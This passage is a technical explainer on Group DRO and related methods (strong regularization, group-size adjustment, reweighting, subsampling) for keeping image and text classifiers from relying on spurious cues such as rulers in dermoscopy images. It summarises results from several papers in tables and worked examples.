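Batches drawn in the original proportions contain few images from the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 images for their image networks. A batch of that size from the ruler dataset would contain, on average, between two and three malignant lesions without a ruler, and about one batch in thirteen would contain none. The group's measured loss would then vary widely between batches or be missing, and the updates to its weight would too.

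A group-balanced batch has 32 images from each of the four groups, which gives steadier estimates but repeats images from small groups more often. Training takes 225 batches to go through the benign lesions without a ruler, but only about six to go through all 200 malignant lesions without one. A large network can memorize images repeated this often, which is one reason Group DRO needs strong regularization.

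The step size for the weights controls how quickly they respond to the group losses. Critical Data's program uses 0.01 by default. In the worked example, one update with that step size would change the weights from 0.25 each to 0.248, 0.251, 0.252 and 0.248. If the losses stayed the same, 100 such updates would have the same effect as one update with a step size of 1. A large step size can make the weights swing from one group to another because of a single batch, while a very small one leaves them almost equal for much of training. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) tried 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for each dataset and kept the value that did best on the validation images. Critical Data's program can also smooth the group losses with a running average.

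Group DRO training can start from the existing ERM model, which already recognises most lesions. Delzer and Bender did this so that every method they compared had the same biased model to correct. However, the ERM model may already fit its training images so closely that its losses are near zero in all four groups, even those where it does badly on new images. The first updates would then barely change the group weights or the model. A team can check for this by calculating the four group losses on the training images before it begins.

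### When one group takes all the weight

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, whatever the cause. If a group's loss is high because its labels are wrong, more training on that group won't fix the problem.

Piratla and colleagues showed this with artificial data in three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. They flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups and trained a linear classifier, which could not memorize the errors. The noisy group's loss stayed higher than the other groups' losses, so Group DRO ended up training on that group alone. They compared Group DRO with their own method, Common Gradient Descent, which favours the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss across all groups. The worst-group test loss was 0.35 with Group DRO and 0.25 with Common Gradient Descent. In a similar test with handwritten digit images, worst-group accuracy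 was 85.9% with Group DRO and 88.8% with Common Gradient Descent.

The groups in that experiment contained both classes, but wrong diagnoses have a similar effect when each group has only one. Suppose 20% of the images recorded as malignant without a ruler show benign lesions, and a good model gives each of these a 5% chance of malignancy and every other lesion a 95% chance of its true class. Each misdiagnosed image has a loss of 3.0, so the group's average loss is 0.64, compared with 0.05 for the other groups. With a step size of 0.01, the noisy group's weight would grow to about 360 times that of any other group in 1,000 updates, or about 13 epochs (passes through the training data). The model could reduce the group's loss only by predicting malignancy for more benign-looking lesions, which would raise the loss of the benign groups.

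*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, by Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), concludes from earlier studies that label noise can severely weaken many methods for removing shortcuts, whether or not they use group labels. Its experiments include noise only in the minority groups, which is especially harmful because those groups have few correctly labeled images to offset the errors.

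According to Critical Data's documentation, weight building up on one group is a sign that the group is hard and that the model may rely on a shortcut. Noisy labels also cause this build-up, so the weights alone can't identify the cause. The team should look at the images with the highest losses in the group. If many have a doubtful diagnosis, the team should correct those labels or remove the images before changing the step size, since a smaller step only delays the build-up.

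Piratla and colleagues also tested Group DRO on four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world changes between training and test data. It did worse than ERM in four of five comparisons, mostly by small margins. Those four comparisons are less relevant to artifact removal because their groups were not crossed with class, and three of them tested the model on sources absent from training, which no mixture of the training groups can represent. The fifth used online comments grouped by both class and an attribute, as in the ruler example, and Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

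### Multi-Expert DRO

Group DRO trains a single classifier for all groups. Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025), in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that this is too restrictive when the best decision rule differs between groups. Their method, Multi-Expert DRO, shares one feature-extraction network across groups but gives each group its own head, the final layer that turns features into class scores.

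Every head also has to work on the other groups. If *R<sub>ij</sub>* is the loss of head *i* on images from group *j*, then four groups give 16 losses, and the objective is:

$$\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{ii}(\theta) + \gamma \max_{\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_{ij} R_{ij}(\theta) \right]$$

The weights λ<sub>ij</sub> add up to 1, and the algorithm updates them with the same exponential rule as Group DRO. The first sum trains each head on its own group. The second part penalizes the worst combination of head and group, and γ sets its importance. At inference, an image's group is unknown, so the program either averages the outputs of all the heads or weights them for each image with a small additional network.

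The second part is essential when the groups are defined by class as well as by artifact. Every image in the group "malignant without a ruler" is malignant, so the classifier's head could reach zero loss on that group by labeling every image malignant. Only the losses on the benign groups discourage this.

| Worst-group accuracy | Group DRO | Multi-Expert DRO |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 85.7% | 89.4% |
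| Waterbirds | 84.1% | 86.3% |
| Mean of eight SubpopBench datasets | 67.4% | 69.5% |

Average accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2% on CelebA and from 96.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. On SubpopBench, a collection of datasets for testing accuracy by group, weighting the heads for each image raised the mean to 70.0%. To check whether the extra heads alone explained the gain, Jeong and colleagues trained several heads separately with ordinary Group DRO and averaged them. The mean was then 67.8%, so most of the improvement came from the new objective.

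The gain is modest for a more complicated method. Simple reweighting scored 68.7% on the same benchmark. On the benchmark's one medical dataset, of chest X-rays, reweighting reached 75.7% and Multi-Expert DRO 75.0%. The new objective covers more combinations of head and group, but all the images still come from the original groups, so it does not directly protect against a new style of ruler.

### Hierarchical ambiguity sets

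*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, by Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), directly addresses changes within a group. "Ambiguity set" is another name for 𝒬, the set of distributions that the test images might follow. The paper's ambiguity set is hierarchical because it allows the group proportions to change and the distribution of images within each group to shift by a limited amount.

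The method measures these shifts in the network's features, the output *z*(*x*) of the last layer before the final classification. It allows the features of each image in group *g* to move by up to ε/√*n<sub>g</sub>*, where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of training images in the group and the team chooses ε. Small groups have a larger limit because their few images are less likely to represent the whole group. In the ruler dataset, the features of a malignant lesion without a ruler could move six times as far as those of a benign lesion without one.

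Training uses the Group DRO algorithm with one addition. After choosing an image, the program moves the image's features a step in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls them back if they exceed the limit. It then uses the loss at the shifted features to update the group weight and the model. With convex losses, the method converges at the same 1/√*T* rate as Group DRO.

Jo and colleagues tested it on versions of three standard datasets in which a minority group changed between training and testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in the training images and all wore glasses in the test images. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, the images in one minority group were upright in training and rotated 90° in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

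| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Hierarchical, original | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| CMNIST | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 93.7% |

On CelebA, an unlabelled change involving glasses lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy by almost 30 points, even though glasses have nothing to do with hair colour. The hierarchical method recovered about 12 of those points, while average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.3%. On the original datasets, it improved worst-group accuracy by about one point or less. The higher Waterbirds scores after the shift come from labelling errors in the original dataset. With those labels corrected, Group DRO reached 94.1% without the shift.

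*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also allows for uncertainty within each group, and estimates the worst case by gradient ascent before updating the group weights. For dermoscopy, this looks most useful when a team knows that rulers or lenses will vary but has images covering only a few types. Jo and colleagues did not test the method on medical images, and a small shift in feature space may not match the change that a new ruler causes. If the team can get even a modest number of images with the new ruler, adding them to the training data is a more direct remedy.

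## Why Group DRO needs strong regularization

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high training losses, so it can correct a model only while some of those losses are still high. A large neural network can drive every group's training loss close to zero. The worst-group objective then has almost nothing to reduce, even if the model still fails on new images from the small groups. Regularization can prevent this by limiting how closely the model fits its training images.

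### How a network can fit every image and still use the ruler

A large network has enough parameters to recognize individual training images by incidental details, such as the position of a hair or a reflection. Suppose a network learns the ruler rule and then memorizes the 1,000 images in the invented dataset that break it. Its training accuracy is 100% in all four groups. New images don't contain the memorized details, so the network classifies them by the ruler and scores 0% in both minority groups. A network that had learned to recognize melanoma could also reach 100% in training, so training accuracy can't distinguish the two.

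If the loss is 0.001 in every group, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both 0.001. Further training can lower either by at most 0.001, so the model is nearly optimal under both ERM and Group DRO.

Changing the group weights has little effect at this stage. With the logarithmic loss, an image's gradient at the model's output is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct class. For an image with a loss of 1.5, 1 − *p* is 0.78, almost 800 times its value for an image with a loss of 0.001. The weights also almost stop diverging. If one group's loss stays at 0.001 and another's at 0.0001, 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.01 change the ratio of their weights by less than 1%.

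The remaining problem is the generalization gap, the difference between a group's loss on new images and its loss on the training images:

$$\delta_g = L_g^{\text{new}} - L_g^{\text{train}}$$

Once the training loss is near zero, almost all of the loss on new images comes from the generalization gap. This gap tends to be larger in small groups because their few images cover less of the variety among lesions.

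### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues showed this by training models with ERM and with Group DRO under three levels of regularization. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on other photographs. For MultiNLI, they used BERT, a language model. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a misleading cue that the sentences contradict each other.

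For standard training, the researchers used the usual settings and trained the models until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, which took 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. An ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty adds the sum of the squared parameters, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. For the strong penalty, the researchers raised this coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. For early stopping, they kept the standard settings but trained the image networks for only one epoch and BERT for three.

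The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Regularization | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
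| Strong ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

CelebA is the clearest case. Under standard training, ERM and Group DRO both classified essentially every training portrait correctly and reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group. With the strong penalty, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% and ERM's fell to 37.8%, so the improvement required both the Group DRO objective and the penalty.

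Regularization lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. On Waterbirds, it fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. A regularized network can't fit every image, and minimizing the average loss leaves the errors in small groups. A team that raises the penalty without changing the objective could therefore increase the model's reliance on the ruler.

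Group DRO lost little average accuracy. With the strong penalty, its average test accuracy was 93.5% on CelebA, compared with 95.8% for ERM, and slightly higher than ERM's on Waterbirds. With early stopping, it lost between 0.6 and 2.8 points across the three datasets.

The Waterbirds results under standard training don't quite fit the argument. Group DRO reached 76.9% and ERM 60.0%, although both had perfect training accuracy. The two objectives have the same value for a perfectly fitted model, but many different models fit the training data perfectly. Group DRO's weights can influence which of them training reaches, because the weights act before the losses vanish. The CelebA results show that a team can't rely on this effect.

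For BERT, seven ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalties from 0.01 to 10 all gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than training with no penalty. Early stopping did help, raising it from 66.4% to 77.7% under Group DRO. Group DRO needs something to stop the model from fitting the training data perfectly, and the best way to do that depends on the model.

### How the penalty and early stopping limit memorization

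With an ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty, the Group DRO objective becomes:

$$\min_\theta \left[ \max_g L_g(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_2^2 \right]$$

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty on large parameters. A feature that recognizes melanoma lowers the loss on many images, while memorizing an image lowers the loss on that image alone. When λ is high enough, memorizing an image adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss. A high λ also discourages very low losses, because they require extreme output scores (logits), which take large parameters to produce. With two classes, a loss of 0.1 requires the correct class's logit to exceed the other's by 2.3, and a loss of 0.001 requires a gap of 6.9.

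In ordinary gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, so it is often named weight decay in software. The fraction is proportional to the learning rate times λ. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues multiplied λ by 1,000 but divided the learning rate by 10, so the fraction was 100 times as large.

Early stopping gives the network fewer updates in which to memorize training examples. An epoch is a poor unit for deciding when to stop, because its length depends on the size of the dataset. With batches of 128, one epoch was about 37 updates on Waterbirds and almost 1,300 on CelebA, and it would be about 78 on the full ruler dataset. A team that copies "one epoch" from another project may train for far too long or too short, and should instead check the group accuracies every few dozen updates.

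There is also some theory linking the penalty to the size of the smallest group. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on how much the losses of a Group DRO model can change when one training example changes. With everything else fixed, the limit β satisfies:

$$\beta \propto \frac{1}{\lambda \, \min_g n_g}$$

Here *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of training images in group *g*. If the smallest group shrank from 200 images to 20, λ would have to be ten times as large to keep the same limit. The derivation requires a strongly convex objective, and the objective for training a whole neural network isn't strongly convex, so the derivation supports the direction of the adjustment more than its exact size.

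### Adjusting for group size

One penalty applies to the whole network, but the generalization gap differs between groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right]$$

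The square root comes from learning theory, where limits on the generalization gap often shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. The team chooses the constant *C*. The next table gives each group's adjustment in the ruler dataset at *C* = 2, and the training loss at which its adjusted loss would be 0.30.

| Group | Images | Adjustment | Training loss for an adjusted loss of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant without a ruler | 200 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
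| Benign with a ruler | 800 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Malignant with a ruler | 1,800 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Benign without a ruler | 7,200 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The adjustment pushes training toward a lower loss in the smallest group, to allow for that group's larger generalization gap. Adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient, so the adjustment acts only through the group weights and would have no effect under ERM. If malignant lesions without a ruler and benign lesions without one had equal training losses, 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.01 would raise the smaller group's weight to more than three times the larger group's.

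On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, and average accuracy barely changed. The smallest group has 1,387 training images in CelebA and 56 in Waterbirds, and the strong penalty had already made the gaps on CelebA more even.

The researchers tried whole-number values of *C* from 0 to 5. On Waterbirds, a value of 2 gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. At 4, the adjustment was too strong, raising accuracy on waterbirds over land but lowering it on landbirds over land. The formula also depends only on the number of images in each group, so 200 similar lesions from a single clinic get the same adjustment as 200 varied lesions from many clinics, even though the varied ones represent their group better.

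The adjustment complements regularization but can't replace it. If the network has already fitted every image, the adjustment will keep moving weight to the smallest group, but this will barely change the network because the gradients from that group's images will be close to zero.

### Recent evidence from pretrained image networks

Newer research has looked for penalties that target a network's features. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, penalize two measures of the size of the feature matrix Φ:

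$$\lambda_1 \lVert \Phi \rVert_* + \lambda_2 \lVert \Phi \rVert_F^2$$

The first measure, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Penalizing it limits how many independent features the network uses, but this penalty alone may discard a useful feature that overlaps with another. The second measure is the sum of the squared entries, and penalizing it helps keep overlapping features together.

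Adding this penalty to Group DRO with a pretrained ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 88.8% on Waterbirds and from 86.3% to 91.4% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 0.3 points on Waterbirds and rose by 2.3 on CelebA. The results for plain Group DRO came from earlier publications, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. With BERT on a set of online comments, worst-group accuracy rose by only about one point, while average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.0%.

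The same paper compares its feature penalty with ordinary weight decay on the final layer, but only under ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.8% with the feature penalty and 78.9% with weight decay. On CelebA, it was 52.6% and 44.8%, respectively. Both CelebA results are far below Group DRO's, which again suggests that a penalty must be combined with an objective that protects the small groups.

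*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the group labels in the penalty. For the ruler dataset, the method would compare the average features of lesions with and without a ruler within each class, then penalize the classifier for relying on the difference. It would also compare benign and malignant lesions with the same ruler status, and reward the classifier for relying on that difference. The method adds both terms to the worst-group loss.

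This method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.6% for Group DRO. Most of that advantage reflects a weak baseline. The Group DRO figure came from an earlier benchmark, whereas Sagawa and colleagues reached 90.5% using Group DRO with a strong penalty and the group-size adjustment. On CelebA, the method reached 91.4%, compared with 89.0% for Group DRO in the same comparison.

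Park and colleagues also tested the penalty from *Elastic Representation* on MetaShift's cat and dog photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, lower than ERM's 82.6%, so the earlier gains did not carry over to that dataset. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a smaller gain from another penalty, which raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 67.3% to 69.4% using fixed features from a small pretrained network.

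These results make feature penalties a reasonable second step. A team retraining a dermoscopy model should first tune the ordinary ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty and the number of updates, because almost any addition can appear to help a poorly regularized baseline.

### Weight decay in large language models

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from language models fine-tuned to label passages in messages between patients and clinicians, with groups for nine kinds of communication, such as shared decision-making. Its method, also called STaR-DRO, is a variant of Group DRO that tracks a running average of each group's loss. It gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult and never lowers the others below their normal weight.

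Raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lowered the validation loss in all nine groups. The reductions ranged from 0.016 to 0.068, with the largest in one of the more difficult groups. Losses across the groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.34 before the change and from 0.21 to 0.29 after it. The paper describes this as roughly halving the spread, but by these figures the spread fell by about a third.

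The result supports strong regularization outside image classification, but it comes from one model and measures loss instead of accuracy. Its groups are also kinds of message and aren't divided by whether an artifact is present. On the same task, standard Group DRO lowered the F1 score for the nine labels by an average of 1.91 points in the three smaller models compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and raised it only in the 70-billion-parameter model, from 79.24 to 80.02. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels found. The researchers tuned weight decay between 0.01 and 0.1, so regularization alone apparently wasn't enough to make standard Group DRO work in the smaller models.

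Weight decay may have helped here but not with BERT because the models were fine-tuned differently. Fodeh and colleagues kept the original parameters fixed and trained small added matrices called adapters, so weight decay shrinks the adapters and pulls the model back towards its pretrained state. When every parameter is trainable, as in the BERT experiments, the same penalty pulls the pretrained parameters towards zero and can damage what the model learned in pretraining. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it suggests trying adapters if a strong penalty harms a pretrained image network's performance in every group.

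### Choosing the penalty and learning rate

For a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50, a sensible first search covers penalties of 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Sagawa and colleagues searched 0.0001, 0.1 and 1 on Waterbirds, and 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1 on CelebA. They found that 0.1 was enough to control overfitting on CelebA's 162,770 training images but not on Waterbirds' 4,795. The ruler dataset is closer in size to Waterbirds, so its search should include 1. Sagawa and colleagues did not use data augmentation (randomly flipping, rotating or recolouring training images). Augmentation makes images harder to memorize, so a team that uses it may need a weaker penalty.

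The learning rate has to change with the penalty. For each penalty, the researchers chose the highest learning rate that still gave stable training:

| Dataset | ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Waterbirds | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | 0.00001 |
| CelebA | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

A strong penalty can make training unstable at a learning rate that was safe before, because ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, which rescales each layer's output. If the penalty halves a layer's parameters, batch normalization restores the output to its former size, but the gradient doubles. The next update is then four times as large relative to the parameters, so learning speeds up as the parameters shrink.

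Feng, Liao and Lin (2026), in *Rank2Replace*, show that weight decay and learning rate interact strongly even when the pretrained network stays fixed and only a small classifier on top of it is trained. At a learning rate of 0.0001, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 improved Group DRO's worst-group accuracy, averaged over four image datasets, from 53.4% to 58.2%. At 0.001, the same change lowered it from 58.3% to 49.3%. Changing the learning rate after tuning weight decay can therefore undo the benefit.

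Average accuracy can hide how sensitive Group DRO is to training settings. Without weight decay, changing the learning rate changed Group DRO's worst-group accuracy by up to 4.9 points, but its mean accuracy across groups by only 0.5 points. The team should compare settings on worst-group validation accuracy, although this measure is noisy when the smallest group has few images.

Penalty coefficients also don't transfer directly between optimizers. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, while Adam rescales the gradient of an ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty along with the rest of the loss gradient. A coefficient of 0.1 can therefore be strong in one optimizer and weak in the other.

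Whatever the settings, the team should record training and validation accuracy for all four groups, because the pattern often indicates what to change:

| Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 100% in every group | Much lower in minority groups | Too little regularization | A stronger penalty or fewer updates |
| Low in every group | Also low in every group | Too much regularization | A weaker penalty or more updates |
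| Higher in minority groups than in large ones | Same pattern | Overcompensation for small groups | A smaller *C* or feature penalty |
| High in large groups, low in minority groups | Same pattern | Group weights too slow to respond, or wrong labels | A check of the labels, then a larger weight step size |

With two classes, a loss close to 0.69 in every group means the model gives each class a probability of about 50% for almost every image. If that persists, the penalty probably far outweighs the classification loss. Wen and colleagues found a milder warning sign on CelebA. As their penalty grew, accuracy rose in the minority groups and fell in the large ones, until accuracy in the minority groups exceeded the average.

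Starting Group DRO gradually can also help with a pretrained network. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes Group DRO as very sensitive to the random starting point and to noisy minority images early in training. Its procedure keeps the group weights equal for the first few epochs, while the new classification layer settles, and then lets them change. It also uses different learning rates for different layers to preserve the pretrained features. The period of equal weights should be short, since the group weights need to start changing before the network has fitted every image.

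## Balancing the groups by reweighting, subsampling or last-layer retraining

Group DRO changes the group weights throughout training. A team can instead balance the groups in advance and minimize the ordinary average loss. Reweighting counts each image from a small group more heavily, and subsampling discards images from large groups. Last-layer retraining keeps the network's learned features and refits only the final layer on balanced data.

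### Reweighting the ruler dataset

The usual weights give every group the same total. If there are *n* training images in *m* groups, and *n<sub>g</sub>* of them are in group *g*, each image in that group gets the weight:

$$w_g = \frac{n}{m \, n_g}$$

| Group | Images | Weight per image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without a ruler | 7,200 | 0.35 | 2,500 |
| Benign with a ruler | 800 | 3.13 | 2,500 |
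| Malignant without a ruler | 200 | 12.5 | 2,500 |
| Malignant with a ruler | 1,800 | 1.39 | 2,500 |

With reweighting, a malignant lesion without a ruler counts 36 times as much as a benign one without a ruler. Reweighting is equivalent to Group DRO with equal initial group weights and a step size of zero for updating them. The ruler-reliant model in the earlier example had losses of 0.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1 in the four groups. Its reweighted loss is 0.73, compared with 0.22 under ERM.

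The program can multiply each image's loss by its weight or draw from each of the four groups with equal probability. Both give the same gradient on average, but training is usually steadier with equal draws, because one unusual image with a weight of 12.5 can dominate the update from a random batch.

Weighting the groups equally also raises the predicted probabilities of malignancy, because it puts half of the total weight on malignant lesions, which make up a fifth of the images. If a lesion's appearance is equally common in both classes, the model will give it a 50% chance of malignancy when the correct figure for this collection is 20%. The team can correct this afterwards by dividing the predicted odds of malignancy by four. It could instead use weights of 0.82, 2.6, 7.4 and 0.29, in the order of the table, which remove the link between ruler and diagnosis but keep a fifth of the total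 weight on malignant lesions. Subsampling and last-layer retraining with equal groups shift the probabilities in the same way.

### Fixed weights compared with Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues compared reweighting with ERM and Group DRO, tuning the ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty and the number of epochs for each method.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
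| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On the two image datasets, reweighting achieved almost nine tenths of Group DRO's improvement in the worst group. The remaining gaps of 3.4 and 5.6 points are no more than about twice the statistical uncertainty in the difference. But on MultiNLI, reweighting did worse than ERM. MultiNLI's smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 sentence pairs, so each pair in that group gets a weight of about 23. The researchers suggest that this overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

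Inverse-frequency weights depend only on group size, although some groups are harder to learn than others. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss is θ² on one group and 2(1 − θ)² on another. With equal weights, training settles at θ = 0.67, where the losses are 0.44 and 0.22. The lowest possible worst-group loss is 0.34, at θ = 0.59, where the two losses are equal. Training reaches this solution with fixed weights of 0.59 on the first group and 0.41 on the second.

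Sagawa and colleagues prove that the Group DRO solution also minimizes a weighted average of the group losses for some fixed weights, if the loss is continuous and convex and if the allowed parameters and the possible test distributions each form a closed, bounded and convex set. The proof uses a standard duality result to swap the minimum over models and the maximum over group weights.

This fails when the loss is not convex, as with a whole neural network. The paper's counterexample has two data points and one parameter. The best compromise gives a loss of 0.6 on both points. Two other parameter values each give a low loss on one point and a loss of 1.0 on the other.

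If the low loss is zero, no weights lead to the compromise. When the first point has a weight *w* of at least one half, the parameter value that suits it has a weighted loss of 1 − *w*, which is at most 0.5. When the second point has the larger weight, the value that suits that point has a weighted loss below 0.5. The compromise has a weighted loss of 0.6 whatever the weights are, so reweighted training never leads to it. Group DRO does, because the compromise has a worst loss of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for each of the other two values.

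Suitable weights may still exist for a particular network, but they depend on the solution the team is looking for, so finding them would mean solving the Group DRO problem anyway.

### Why weights lose their effect in large networks

Reweighting needs strong regularization for much the same reason as Group DRO does. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on CelebA with the reweighted loss. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. Networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60% of that group, although their average error was lower.

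The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Let *s* be an image's margin, the amount by which its score favours the correct class. Once the margin is large, the logarithmic loss is close to *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>, and multiplying it by a weight *w* gives:

$$w \, e^{-s} = e^{-(s - \ln w)}$$

A weight 36 times as large therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 36, or about 3.6. If the model can separate the classes perfectly and nothing limits its parameters, training keeps raising the margins, and a fixed offset of 3.6 matters less and less. With or without weights, the direction of the parameters approaches the same max-margin classifier:

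$$\max_{\lVert \theta \rVert = 1} \; \min_i \; y_i \, (\theta \cdot x_i)$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The group weights have disappeared from the problem.

Many different models can fit every training image, and training tends towards the one with the smallest parameters. According to Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, this favours the model that has to memorize the fewest images. In the ruler dataset, a network that uses the ruler rule must memorize the 1,000 images that break it. A network that uses the lesion rule, which is right on 85% of images, must memorize 1,500, so training tends to favour the ruler rule.

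The researchers make this precise for a linear model with one feature for the true class, one for the artifact and many noise features that it can use to memorize. Let *n*<sub>min</sub> be the number of minority images, *n* the number of all training images, σ² the size of the noise, and the γ's constants. The smallest parameters that fit the data then satisfy:

$$\lVert \theta_{\text{artifact}} \rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2 \, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert \theta_{\text{true}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3 \, n}{\sigma^2}$$

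A classifier that relies on the artifact needs larger weights as the number of minority images grows, while one that relies on the true feature needs larger weights as the whole dataset grows. One theorem shows that the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, but it assumes that minority images make up no more than about one in 2,000. In simulations, the problem appeared even when they made up one in ten, the same proportion as in the ruler dataset, and disappeared when the groups were equal in size.

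### Subsampling the ruler dataset

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest one. In the ruler dataset, it keeps all 200 malignant lesions without a ruler and 200 randomly chosen images from each of the other three groups. This leaves 800 of the original 10,000 images, or 8%, and discards 7,000 of the 7,200 benign lesions without a ruler.

This changes which rule leaves fewer images to memorize. The ruler rule is now wrong on 400 of the 800 images, and the lesion rule on only 120. A large network that fits all 800 is therefore more likely to use the lesion, even without regularization.

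The CelebA results are consistent with this account. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a large network on a subsample of 3.4% of the portraits, and its worst-group error was 15.1%. The best reweighted network was a small one trained on all the portraits, and its worst-group error was 25.6%. The two networks had almost the same average error, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger networks had lower average and worst-group error.

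*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for testing and improving robustness, cites a related theory by Chaudhuri and colleagues about the tails of each group. A max-margin boundary depends on the most extreme images, and a larger group usually has more extreme ones. If a feature follows a normal distribution, the most extreme of 7,200 images lies about 3.8 standard deviations from the mean on average, compared with 2.7 for 200 images. The larger group therefore pushes the boundary towards the smaller one, and making the groups equal in size removes this effect.

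A smaller dataset helps only if its groups are balanced. A random sample of 800 images from the ruler dataset would include only about 16 malignant lesions without a ruler, and the ruler would predict the diagnosis as well as before. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on small random subsets of Waterbirds kept a high average accuracy while their worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

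Some methods choose images automatically, for example by how far a model's prediction is from the correct label. In tests across ten datasets, choosing difficult images sometimes weakened the link between the class and the misleading feature, but did not reliably make the models trained on them more robust. An image can be difficult for reasons unrelated to the artifact, so these methods are a poor substitute for artifact labels when a team decides which images to discard.

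### How the simple methods performed with equal tuning

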